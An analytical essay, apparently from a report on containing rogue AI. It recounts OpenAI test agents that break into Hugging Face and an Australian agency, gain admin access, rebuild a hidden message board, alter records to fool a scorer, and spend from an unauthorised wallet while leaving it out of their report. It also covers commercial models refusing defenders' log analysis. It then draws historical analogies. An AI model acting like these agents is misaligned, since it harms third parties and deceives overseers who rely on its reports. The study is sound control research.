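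The defenders lacked early notice. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that a weekend warning could previously take until Monday to reach anyone.

OpenAI had missed better chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents caused an outage. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, the staff who dealt with the outage did not know what the other team had seen, and wiped the agents' message board without knowing it existed. The agents had a new one within two days. Someone at OpenAI had part of the evidence weeks before the attack, but the people able to stop the agents did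 not understand what they were dealing with, so the detection lag continued.

OpenAI's first discovery exposed almost nothing, because the staff were fixing an outage and not looking for a conspiracy. This is a warning about one of the more hopeful assumptions in the earlier model of a hidden AI, that the first discovery exposes every other attempt.

### An incumbent's computers without its permission

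The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so they had an incumbent's electricity, processors and network connections, and they used them for something OpenAI had not authorised. Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI systems use their own company's servers while faking the signs of useful work, had partly come true. Some of the agents altered records of their earlier actions, though they did so to fool the test's scorer.

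Hugging Face could block the agents from its systems but could not shut them down. From 13 to 19 July, the agents turned to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a group of research computers. OpenAI had more control over them. Once it understood the problem, it stopped the test runs, then deactivated and encrypted the model that had led the attack. A rogue AI that runs on its developer's machines can have enormous resources while nobody is watching, but the developer can remove them all within hours.

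METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or protect it from a determined shutdown. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The July events fit the report's judgement fairly well, since the agents went largely unnoticed for weeks but OpenAI traced the attack to them within two days of starting to investigate.

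To stop them, OpenAI accepted stricter controls that slowed its research, and it delayed some training (OpenAI, 2026). A company that fears its competitors will be tempted to keep such a slowdown short.

### Activity that outsiders found

OpenAI still describes the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe activity of this kind by its models that it has identified, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. But there were many lesser cases, and outsiders brought several of them to light:

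- Agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki for about two months, Fortune (2026) reported.
- Independent researchers then found traces on at least 12 more websites, which they attributed to a separate group of agents, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found strong evidence of similar activity as early as March. It also found signs that the activity continued until at least 16 September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, according to Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*.

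In June the agents also broke into an Australian agency that held data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, and the prime minister complained about the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Cooperation between institutions is a weaker advantage when the institution that knows most has reasons to keep quiet. According to Fortune, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI after the July attack whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company refused to answer.

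In another case, on 26 June, OpenAI asked a model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and run it on a test network. The model could not get free test tokens, so it spent tokens of little real value from a wallet it had no permission to use, and left this out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the spending on 25 September, when it audited old runs, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*.

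| Activity | Began | Who found out, and when | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | About 2 days |
| The same intrusion | 11 July | OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible on 20 July | 9 days |
| Unauthorised internet access at OpenAI | 26 May | OpenAI's security investigators, from 19 July | About 8 weeks |
| Breach of the Australian agency | June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | More than 2 months |
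| Use of the test wallet | 26 June | OpenAI's auditors, on 25 September | 3 months |

All of these lags are shorter than the six months an average attempt lasts in the earlier model. A rogue AI that needed more than three years to grow would have little chance if discovery always came this fast. However, the agents focused on deceiving a scorer and did not try very hard to hide from security staff. The table also leaves out anything not yet found.

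### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face first sent its logs to commercial AI models for analysis. The logs were full of attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. According to Forlini, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with open weights that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company.

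Hugging Face called this "the asymmetry problem", because no usage policy had restrained the attacker. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. The defenders therefore faced less restricted models from one leading developer while getting refusals from another developer's models.

The refusals affected the reconstruction of the attack, not the alarm that revealed it, so they probably did not lengthen the intrusion. They would matter more in a longer attack, where defenders have to find out what an intruder controls while it is still inside.

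The obstacle was a supplier's policy, not the law, since a company may examine its own logs. The supplier's software checked the text of each request but had no information about who had sent it or why. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to vet it before an attack. It did not conclude that commercial models should have no safeguards.

Developers have since made it easier for defenders to get permission. OpenAI had added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme by 21 July, eight days after the agents lost their access. Anthropic already had a programme that relaxed safeguards for vetted security professionals, and it announced a larger version in October in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Its generally available models still block most cybersecurity work, to limit what criminals can do with them.

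The new version has three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers responding to attacks and analysing malicious software, including the kind of work Hugging Face needed. Individuals must show a government identity document, and organisations must also supply their registration details. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives a two-day target for decisions. The higher tiers, for people who test systems by attacking them, take longer.

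The agents spent about two days inside Hugging Face, so a firm that applied when it detected an attack might not be approved until the attack was over. The programme therefore mainly helps firms that join in advance. An outside security firm working for a victim needs a further approval, which takes about a week. Members generally have to let their data be retained so that Anthropic can check for misuse, whereas Hugging Face had kept everything on its own machines. Anthropic can also withdraw access, and it warns that the model may still refuse some requests from approved users.

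Identity checks favour incumbents. Hugging Face can prove that it is a registered company with a security team, while a rogue AI would need a front. But a rogue AI could avoid the checks by using an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to match its own agents' abilities soon.

Anthropic has also tried giving defenders the results of its strongest models without letting them instruct the models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. An attacker who got hold of the tool could not easily make the model write an attack. But a person must approve every repair, so users can repair their code only as fast as they can review the suggestions.

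These programmes may matter most in the near future. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief "defender's window", in which AI can give defenders a real but possibly temporary advantage. Defenders benefit less from this window if they spend it waiting for permission.

### Should allied AI always obey the law?

The refusals raise the question of how an allied AI should decide what it may do. One answer is that it should obey the law. A law-abiding AI could have helped Hugging Face read its logs, and would have stayed out of the company's servers.

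Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, and three colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents in high-stakes settings should refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and will break the law for them. The threat of prison deters many human henchmen but does not deter an AI. Prosecuting the user afterwards may come too late, and may be impossible if the user is powerful or hard to find. The danger is greatest in government, where obedient AI could replace officials and soldiers who might refuse illegal orders.

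The proposal concentrates on important rules, such as the core of constitutional and criminal law, and does not require an AI to follow every regulation to the letter. Today's models can read a statute and reason about how it applies, so programmers do not have to translate each rule into code, as they once expected. The proposal would give AI agents legal duties, but not necessarily rights.

An AI can understand a rule and still break it, as OpenAI's agents showed. One of them noted in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. The model that used the test wallet also considered whether it had permission, and decided that the spending was acceptable because the tokens had no cash value. According to Grigera Naón, OpenAI concluded that a model can end up relying on its own estimate of the harm instead of getting the owner's permission.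 A law-following AI would ask whether the owner had agreed. That question is usually easier to answer than whether an act will do harm, and it leaves less room for rationalization.

Laws written for people can leave gaps when AI agents act. In Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, the judges held that a federal law against unauthorised access to computers applies to persons. An AI instructed to obey only the laws that bind it might conclude that this law does not bind it. The duties in O'Keefe's proposal are meant to close such gaps by holding an AI agent to rules that a person in its place would have to follow.

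The 2026 paper *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* proposes research on getting AI systems to comply with legal rules. It also covers borrowing the methods lawyers use to interpret rules and using legal concepts as models for making AI trustworthy. The law of agency shows how this might help. An agent has only the authority that she can reasonably believe she was given, so an employee whose boss tells her to win a contract at any cost knows that she may not burgle a rival's office. An AI that read its instructions in the same way would not take an order to solve a hacking test as permission to attack another company.

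The paper limits its proposal to rules that come from legitimate institutions, because an AI that obeyed any law would also enforce the laws of a government that had abolished elections. But someone then has to judge which institutions are legitimate. If the AI makes that judgement, it has a reason to disobey whenever it thinks a government has gone too far. If its owner does, a coup leader could tell it that the new government is legitimate.

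Obeying the law limits an allied AI's options as well as slowing it down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had set up a base in software that a customer was running at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. If Hugging Face's AI had traced them there, it would have had to contact Modal, the customer or the police to stay within the law, because American law generally forbids victims of an attack from breaking into someone else's computer in return. An AI that ignored the law could have broken in and deleted the agents' tools within seconds, but it might also have destroyed the work of a customer whose only fault was leaving a program unsecured.

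The authorities can sometimes do lawfully what a victim cannot, but they take longer. In April 2021 a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to remove hackers' back doors from hundreds of privately owned servers without asking the owners first. Hackers had been exploiting flaws in the servers' software since at least January. Human institutions have accepted similar disadvantages before. Banks wait for one official to approve another's request, as in the Bangladesh Bank theft, and armies hold back to spare civilians, as in Afghanistan.

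The law already allows for some emergencies, so a hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin to survive. An AI that could invoke such exceptions on its own authority would regain some speed, but the test wallet shows how easily a model can reason its way to an unjustified exception. Legislatures could instead decide in advance what an AI may do in an emergency, much as the UK did when it let banks delay suspicious payments. They would be more willing to grant those powers to an AI that reliably stayed within them, and the powers might restore some of the speed the AI loses by obeying the law.

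Hugging Face seems to have lost little by staying within the law. It expelled the agents lawfully, and an earlier warning would have helped it more than permission to hack. The law would hinder defenders more against a rogue AI that had spread across rented servers in a dozen countries. They would own few of the machines they needed to switch off, and might have to persuade a different company or court for each one.

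## The Bangladesh Bank theft: how slowly institutions decide

Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own servers without asking anyone, but a bank whose money has already left has to persuade other banks to stop the transfer. In February 2016, Bangladesh's central bank took from Thursday night to Tuesday morning to get a request in front of the bank holding its money. By then, thieves had withdrawn almost all of the $81 million from the accounts.

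### Thursday to Tuesday

Bangladesh Bank kept part of its dollar reserves at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. At about 8 p.m. on Thursday 4 February, as the weekend began in Dhaka, hackers started sending payment orders in Bangladesh Bank's name over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions. It was still morning in New York. A timeline by the Philippine investigative journalism centre PCIJ (2020) lists 35 orders totalling $951 million.

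The New York Fed had rejected the orders once that day because of formatting errors, and the thieves sent them again. This time it paid five, worth $101 million. It blocked the other 30, worth $850 million, because of questions about the recipients, Fortune (2016) reported. Luck played a part. The orders mentioned a bank branch on Jupiter Street in the Philippines, and staff looked more closely because Jupiter was also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran.

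One of the five payments, for $20 million, was meant for a foundation in Sri Lanka, but the thieves had typed "fundation". Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, and a Sri Lankan bank both asked Bangladesh Bank about it. Their questions led to the payment being cancelled and the money returned, according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*.

The other four payments went to accounts at RCBC, a Philippine bank. Someone had opened these accounts nine months earlier with $500 each and left them untouched. According to Inquirer's *Timeline* (2016), RCBC's computers credited the money by straight-through processing, which means no employee had to look at it first.

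On Friday morning the few staff on duty in Dhaka found that the printer for SWIFT messages was not working. They did not discover the theft until Saturday. Nobody had answered two messages, dated 4 February, in which the New York Fed queried "doubtful" payments. Financial Advisor took these details from an internal Bangladesh Bank document. That Saturday, officials sent New York four emails and a fax, and called a number from the Fed's website. Nobody was there to answer on Saturday or Sunday.

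On Monday Bangladesh Bank got its SWIFT connection working again, saw that $101 million was gone, and asked RCBC to freeze the money. Monday was Chinese New Year, a public holiday in the Philippines, and RCBC did not receive the request until Tuesday. By then its branch had processed withdrawals of about $58 million. About $68,000 was left in the four accounts.

| Day | Bangladesh Bank | New York Fed | RCBC |
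|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February | Open, but closed by the time of the theft | Open: pays five orders | Open |
| Friday 5 February | Weekend: the printer is not working | Open | Open: the first withdrawals |
| Saturday 6 February | Weekend: duty staff discover the theft | Weekend | Weekend |
| Sunday 7 February | Open | Weekend | Weekend |
| Monday 8 February | Open: asks RCBC to freeze the money | Open | Public holiday |
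| Tuesday 9 February | Open | Open | Open: about $58 million leaves |

No day between Thursday and Tuesday was a working day at all three banks. More than half of the $81 million was probably still at RCBC when the request to freeze it was sent, so the holiday alone may have cost Bangladesh over $50 million.

An allied AI could have worked through the weekend, and one on duty in Dhaka that night could have read the New York Fed's queries and replied within seconds. But it would have needed permission to cancel the central bank's payments without first consulting a person. The New York Fed would also have needed a reason to trust the reply, since it had just received 35 false orders from the same address and paid five of them. The Fed has since opened a 24-hour hotline for central banks, which solves the simplest part of the problem by letting them reach it at any hour.

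### Ten years of trying to get the money back

Bangladesh has recovered about $35 million of the $101 million. Sri Lanka returned $20 million, and about $15 million came from a man in the Philippines who brought wealthy gamblers to casinos and surrendered what he still had. Much of the rest had passed through casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not cover until 2017. By the time a Philippine court froze the accounts on 1 March 2016, 26 days after the theft, they were nearly empty.

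The punishments came later still. The Philippine central bank fined RCBC a record 1 billion pesos, about $21 million, in August 2016. In January 2019 a court convicted the branch manager, Maia Deguito, of eight counts of money laundering and sentenced her to between 32 and 56 years in prison, according to Inquirer's *WHAT WENT BEFORE*. Bangladesh Bank sued RCBC in New York the next month. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2020, and Bangladesh Bank sued again in a state court.

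In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, though the order doesn't by itself bind RCBC, which is in Manila. The criminal investigation in Bangladesh has moved even more slowly. In August 2026 a judge gave the investigators until 14 September to submit their report, according to BSS's *Probe report in BB reserve heist case on Sept 14* (2026). On 25 November bdnews24.com (2026) reported the hundredth postponement of the report.

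Still, banks stopped or reversed $870 million of the $951 million, over 90%, and they did nearly all of that before anyone in Dhaka knew about the theft. Routine checks by banks handling the transfers on their way to the thieves' accounts saved the money.

### Bybit: a theft with few banks in the way

On 21 February 2025, thieves took between $1.4 billion and $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. Senior Bybit staff had approved all the transfers (S&P Global, 2025), believing they were approving a routine one. Bybit's approval process therefore slowed every honest transfer without preventing this theft.

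Cryptocurrency networks run day and night, so the thieves did not need to wait for a holiday. They took about ten days to move the stolen ether, the main currency in the theft, out of the addresses that first received it. According to ForkLog, they converted more than 84% of it, worth about $1.21 billion, into bitcoin through THORChain, a currency-swapping service that no single company controls. Some of THORChain's operators voted to halt trading in ether, but others soon reversed the vote.

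Whether anyone could freeze the stolen funds depended on their form. Ether has no issuer with the power to freeze it. Tether, a company that issues a digital dollar, can freeze its own coins wherever they are, and it froze $181,000 of them. mETH Protocol, which issues a token called cmETH, made the largest recovery in the first days. The thieves tried to withdraw 15,000 cmETH, worth roughly $43.5 million, but mETH Protocol blocked them and sent the tokens to an address outside their control, according to The Block's *Bybit offers 10% bounty to anyone who assists in recovering funds*.

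Exchanges can also freeze whatever a thief deposits with them, if they want to. One called eXch refused Bybit's requests, and German authorities shut it down about ten weeks after the theft.

By August 2026 Bybit had recovered about $48.4 million, and more than 28 exchanges and custodians were holding another $30.5 million, according to AAP. Together these sums are between 5% and 6% of what the thieves took. The recovered sum seems to include the cmETH tokens. If it does, most of it came from a single decision in the first few days, and 18 months of tracing and police work added very little.

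The Bybit theft is a better guide than the Bangladesh Bank theft to how a rogue AI might store money. The AI would hold assets that no company can freeze, so UK police with an account freezing order would have no bank to serve it on. The AI would become vulnerable to freezing again whenever it wanted to buy something from a seller who accepts only ordinary money.

### Why institutions wait

The New York Fed and RCBC each waited because of rules and incentives that make sense on most days, not because anyone there was unsure whether theft was wrong.

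Liability is probably the strongest of these. Under American law on bank transfers, a bank that checks an order by the security procedure it agreed with its customer can usually treat the order as genuine, even if a thief sent it. The New York Fed pointed out in 2016 that the orders had passed SWIFT's standard checks. But a bank that wrongly refuses a genuine order may owe its customer interest and costs, so a clerk with a vague suspicion is safer paying. The clerk at the receiving bank has a similar problem, because an account holder can sue over a frozen account. In the Philippines, strict secrecy rules also protected dollar deposits.

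Once the receiving bank has accepted a payment, the sender normally cannot cancel it without that bank's agreement. The request has to go up through the sender's organisation, across to the receiving bank and down to the branch, and at each step someone has to find out whether they are allowed to act. At RCBC, the manager of that branch was later convicted over the theft. Cross-border cases also involve courts in different countries, which do not automatically recognise one another's orders.

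Institutions also wait because most alarms are false. Bybit offered rewards for information about its money and reviewed 5,443 tips in 60 days, of which it judged 70 credible, ForkLog reported. An exchange that froze an account after every tip would have angered many customers. An attacker can exploit this by sending in thousands of plausible tips about innocent people until investigators stop reading them, and a rogue AI could do so with very little effort.

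### Decisions made in advance

Banks that need days to freeze an account can refuse a card payment within seconds. When someone taps a card in a shop, software compares the purchase with the cardholder's habits and scores its risk of fraud. If the score is above a threshold, the bank refuses the payment. Visa said in 2019 that its system weighed more than 500 features of a payment in about a millisecond, and Mastercard said in 2024 that a newer system of its own took less than 50 milliseconds.

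The refusal is a clear example of delegated authority. Nobody approves it, because the bank decided months earlier, when it chose the threshold, and the cardholder agreed to it in the contract.

An example with made-up numbers shows why a bank tolerates wrongful refusals. Suppose 1,000 of every million payments are fraudulent, with an average value of $200, and the software catches 80% of the frauds but wrongly refuses 0.5% of the honest payments. It stops 800 frauds, worth $160,000, and refuses 4,995 honest payments, about six for every fraud it stops. The bank still saves money if each wrongful refusal costs it less than about $32 in lost fees, phone calls and customers who switch to another card. Most probably cost less than that, since the customer can confirm the purchase on a phone and try again.

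Now suppose the bank has to ask a person to check each of the 5,795 flagged payments before refusing it. If a check takes five minutes, that is 483 hours of work to save $160,000, which might still be worth paying for. But the customer would have to wait at the till for those five minutes, or much longer if there was a queue, so the bank would have to let the payment through and try to recover the money afterwards.

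Decisions about card fraud are good candidates for delegation because each is small and easy to reverse, and because one party bears most of the losses from both kinds of error. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, so the bank usually loses money if it approves a fraudulent payment and loses business if it offends a customer by blocking a genuine one. In the Bangladesh theft, Bangladesh Bank bore the losses from paying, while the banks in New York and Manila bore the risks of refusing.

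Stock markets delegate much larger decisions to automatic rules. On 6 May 2010, when US share prices were collapsing for no obvious reason, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major stock index future for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover. Nobody had to approve the pause, because the rule was already in force. But on 24 August 2015, similar rules for individual shares and funds caused almost 1,300 halts, which made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

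A central bank could use the same approach by letting an AI hold any payment above $5 million to a person the bank had never paid, until staff in both countries had been at work for a day. That rule would have caught all four payments to RCBC, and it would seldom delay a legitimate payment, since central banks rarely send millions of dollars to private individuals. A patient thief could get around it by sending a few small payments first.

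An institution can give this kind of permission only for actions within its own authority. Bangladesh Bank could have let an AI stop the bank's own payments, but only RCBC or a Philippine authority could have let one freeze an account in Manila.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Institutions move fast when someone they trust warns them early about a danger, but they still take years to finish acting on it. In late 2026, for example, researchers at two AI companies were testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had promptly told the US government and had consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

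Three days earlier, the NSA, which is responsible for protecting classified US systems, and two other agencies had announced that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for these newer methods, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

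Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's cyber security agency learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. The agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and said he did not expect criminals to be able to use it.

This is an unusually valuable kind of default access. Two companies could take a dangerous secret to a government, be believed, and influence when it was announced. They could also start repairing their own systems before most of the world knew about the problem. A rogue AI that made the same discovery could use it to read other people's messages, but it could not warn an ally's government or ask a standards body to check its work. The size of the defenders' head start is unknown because the companies are keeping their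 discovery dates secret. The weaknesses have always been there, so someone else may have found them earlier and kept quiet.

People outside the circle were worse off. On 4 December, Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the agency in charge of civilian cryptography standards had issued one short statement without technical details, and that academic cryptographers had largely been silent. He understood that those who knew the facts were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) wrote in *The world is not ending* that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The officials had a hard choice because naming the algorithms would have helped defenders decide what to replace first but also shown attackers where to look.

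Replacing the affected systems takes far longer than announcing the problem. The NSA told organisations to start by listing where they use the older methods, which many do not know, and to identify equipment they cannot update. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027. Most other American deadlines come from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June.

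| Who | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| US federal agencies | How their most important systems agree on secret keys | 2030 |
| US federal agencies | How those systems sign data to prove where it came from | 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Everything else | 2035 |
| UK organisations | Their highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |

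The federal dates come from Matishak and Martin. Otto reports 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition, so the accounts disagree about the deadline for the last systems. By either account, the two companies plan to finish years before the government they warned. The companies know exactly what is wrong, and they do not have to replace decades-old equipment in thousands of offices.

Britain did not bring its deadline forward after the disclosure, though Whitehouse insisted that the dates "aren't optional". He also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of the country's internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. Those users have delegated authority to the makers of their phones and browsers, which can change the cryptography on millions of machines without asking each owner. But a hospital with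 an old scanner that nobody can update has to buy a new one.

Delay matters even before anyone can break the encryption. An adversary can copy encrypted messages now and keep them until it can read them, as the law firm Skadden (2026) explains in its summary of the executive order. Upgrading a system in 2030 will not protect anything copied from it in 2026.

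## Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021: a recognised government against insurgents

In the summer of 2021, the government of Afghanistan had a seat at the United Nations, an army, an air force and almost 20 years of American backing. By the middle of August it had fallen to the Taliban, an insurgent movement that no country recognised as a government.

### How often the stronger side wins

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars since the early nineteenth century in which one side had at least ten times the other's military power, and argued that the result depends on whether both sides use the same approach. A direct approach aims to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, aims to wear down the enemy's will to fight.

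A note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces the figures from his later book. The stronger side won 77% of the 151 wars in which both sides took the same approach, but only 36% of the 22 in which they took opposite approaches. The second figure rests on just 14 victories for the weaker side. The weaker side also won about 35 of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, so a difference in approach does not explain most of its victories.

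This scheme counts attacks on civilians as an indirect approach, so a strong army that terrorises villages is fighting in the same way as the guerrillas. The theory predicts that a strong army will usually win this way, but will often lose if it keeps to the laws of war and sends its tanks after the guerrillas.

*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers only insurgencies, 286 of them between 1800 and 2005. Great powers defeated the insurgents in 81% of cases before the First World War and 40% afterwards. Other states' success rate fell from 80% to 33%.

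Lyall and Wilson mainly blame motor vehicles. Nineteenth-century armies bought or seized their food locally, so they learned who held power in each village and who might help them. Modern armies live on large bases, eat imported food and drive past the people they need to question. Lyall and Wilson call the result "information starvation". In Vietnam, for example, American officials usually judged villages guarded by marines on foot to be more reliable than similar villages guarded by mechanised army units.

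The main dispute is over what to count, and the treatment of draws greatly affects the results. In their percentages, Lyall and Wilson count a draw, in which the government concedes some of the rebels' demands, as a loss. If governments won four wars in ten, lost three and drew three, their success rate would be 40% by this method and 57% if draws were left out. Balcells and Kalyvas, who sorted civil wars by how the two sides fought, found that incumbents tend to win the irregular ones.

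Lyall and Wilson also object to Arreguín-Toft's list of wars because it mixes guerrilla wars with conventional wars and urban revolts, and they consider the ten-to-one threshold arbitrary. Armies also change strategy during a war, so a researcher has to decide afterwards which one to count. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, accepts that incumbents now win less often, but attributes this to the loss of political advantages that colonial rulers once had rather than to changes in how armies fight.

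Ben Connable and Martin Libicki examined 89 insurgencies in *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a study for the research organisation RAND. The median insurgency lasted ten years, and governments' chances of winning improved slightly as a war went on. Outside support made much more difference than duration. Insurgents with a state sponsor won twice as often as they lost, but those whose sponsor withdrew completely lost four times as often as they won.

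Governments could suffer in the same way from losing a sponsor. They did slightly better with no outside help than with money and equipment alone, and they almost always became dependent on the help they received. Governments that were democratic only in name won about 15% of the time, though only about half of their 15 wars had a clear result.

By these averages, the length of the war slightly favoured the Afghan government in early 2021, but the government's disputed elections and departing sponsor counted heavily against it. RAND warns against using such averages to predict the outcome of a single war.

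The figures also leave out most of the rebels whom governments stop early, because Lyall and Wilson included a conflict only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 on each side. We can therefore infer little from the 40% figure about a rogue AI that has just copied itself to a rented server. The figure is more relevant to one that has already grown large enough to fight a long campaign.

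### The collapse

According to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the US government's inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), the United States spent nearly $90 billion on Afghanistan's army, air force and police. It supplied more than 600,000 weapons, 80,000 vehicles and 300 aircraft.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 February 2020 | The US agrees with the Taliban to withdraw all its troops and contractors |
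| 14 April 2021 | President Biden announces that the withdrawal will go ahead |
| May 2021 | At least 26 outposts and bases in four provinces surrender after private talks |
| 2 July 2021 | US forces finish leaving Bagram, one of their main air bases |
| 6 August 2021 | The first provincial capital falls |
| 15 August 2021 | President Ashraf Ghani flees and the Taliban enter his palace |

The Taliban captured 33 of the country's 34 provinces within ten days of 6 August. By the time they reached Kabul, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved.

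Some of the causes were material. The United States carried out 7,423 air strikes in 2019 but far fewer after the agreement. The Afghan air force could not make up the difference, because it depended on American contractors for maintenance and three-quarters of those contractors left between April and June 2021. Helicopters that contractors had repaired within a day now went to Dubai for weeks or months. The army relied on aircraft to supply its scattered outposts, and some outposts ran out of food, water and ammunition.

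The army was also smaller than its payroll showed, because the payroll included "ghost soldiers" who did not exist or did not turn up. Shortly before the collapse, one official reportedly learned that 700 police officers were defending the city of Kandahar, not the 14,000 he had believed.

Even so, the Taliban took most districts and provinces by negotiation. Their committees telephoned the commanders of surrounded outposts and offered to spare the troops in return for their weapons. Village elders were sent to guarantee the offer. The Taliban also pressured soldiers' families and sometimes paid cash. In Laghman province, after ten days of talks over seven outposts, at least 120 soldiers and police handed over their weapons and left safely.

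International recognition had brought the government money and weapons, but it did not make soldiers willing to die for the government. Turnout at the last presidential election was only about 10%, according to an estimate in SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022), and many Afghans saw the government as corrupt. A former interior minister told SIGAR, "Nobody wanted to die for Ghani". Even the government's main ally, despite recognising it, left it out of the talks with the Taliban over the withdrawal.

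The former government's recognition lasted longer abroad than at home. After the Taliban took power, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in New York, and no country recognised the Taliban's government until Russia did in July 2025. The freeze and the lack of recognition hurt the Taliban, but they came too late to help the government it had overthrown.

Inside the country, the Taliban took over much of what the government had built. They used its American weapons and vehicles, and put their own people in charge of ministries while keeping most of the junior civil servants. The finance and health ministries and the central bank continued some of their basic work. The Taliban thus gained the cooperation of civil servants, which had been an advantage for the old government.

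### Why support can vanish faster than resources

A commander's decision to keep fighting depended partly on whether he expected the government to survive. Standing firm would let him keep his job if the government survived, but he might die for it if the government fell. A commander who surrendered early might instead go home with cash and an amnesty.

Suppose that, compared with surrendering, a man defending the government gains b by standing firm if it survives and loses c if it falls. If he puts the probability of survival at p, he should fight only if pb > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(b + c). If dying is nine times as bad for him as keeping his job is good, he needs to be more than 90% sure that the government will last, so he might surrender even if he thinks it will probably win.

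Each surrender also makes the next more likely. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a similar process in riots, and his example can be adapted to an army with 100 outposts, one of which the enemy captures. One of the remaining commanders will surrender once one outpost has fallen, another once two have fallen, and so on up to 99. After the first capture, the other 99 outposts surrender one after another. But if the most nervous commander waits for two outposts to fall instead of one, nobody surrenders. The two armies have the same weapons and almost the same morale, so an observer who counted soldiers and aircraft could not tell which one would collapse.

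American officials seem to have made this kind of mistake. SIGAR found that the US military and intelligence agencies overestimated how long the Afghan forces would last because they had not considered morale. They could have learned from what followed the 2001 invasion. David Barno, a retired general who had commanded US forces in Afghanistan, recalled that Afghan factions also changed sides overnight then, when the Taliban were losing.

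The evidence for this explanation comes largely from interviews, many of them with former Afghan officials who had reasons to blame the Americans or one another. The US defence and state departments refused SIGAR access to their staff. A material explanation is also possible, since a commander without water or bullets may surrender regardless of what he expects to happen in Kabul. Huth, Lichbach and colleagues (2015) argue that rebels' success in civil wars depends more on their material strength than on winning civilians' loyalty.

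The fall of Kabul is harder to explain by shortages alone. A squadron commander told SIGAR that he arrived on 14 August with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the city. When Ghani left the next day, the pilots still had working helicopters but no government to defend, and anyone who could fly an aircraft fled to Tajikistan or Uzbekistan. But the army corps in Helmand province fought on for two days after the president's escape and stopped only when ordered to, so some soldiers' loyalty did not depend on winning.

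An earlier Afghan government, led by Mohammad Najibullah, lasted about three years after Soviet troops left in 1989, which suggests that a sponsor's departure need not bring a government down so quickly. It fell a few months after Soviet aid ended. The anthropologist Thomas Barfield, whom SIGAR interviewed, credits Najibullah's leadership for its survival. Continued aid probably helped too, because it gave his allies reason to expect him to last. Ghani's government still had promises of American money, but SIGAR (2026) concluded in its final report that the Afghan forces could not survive without a sustained American military presence.

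### Who loses support when civilians are hurt

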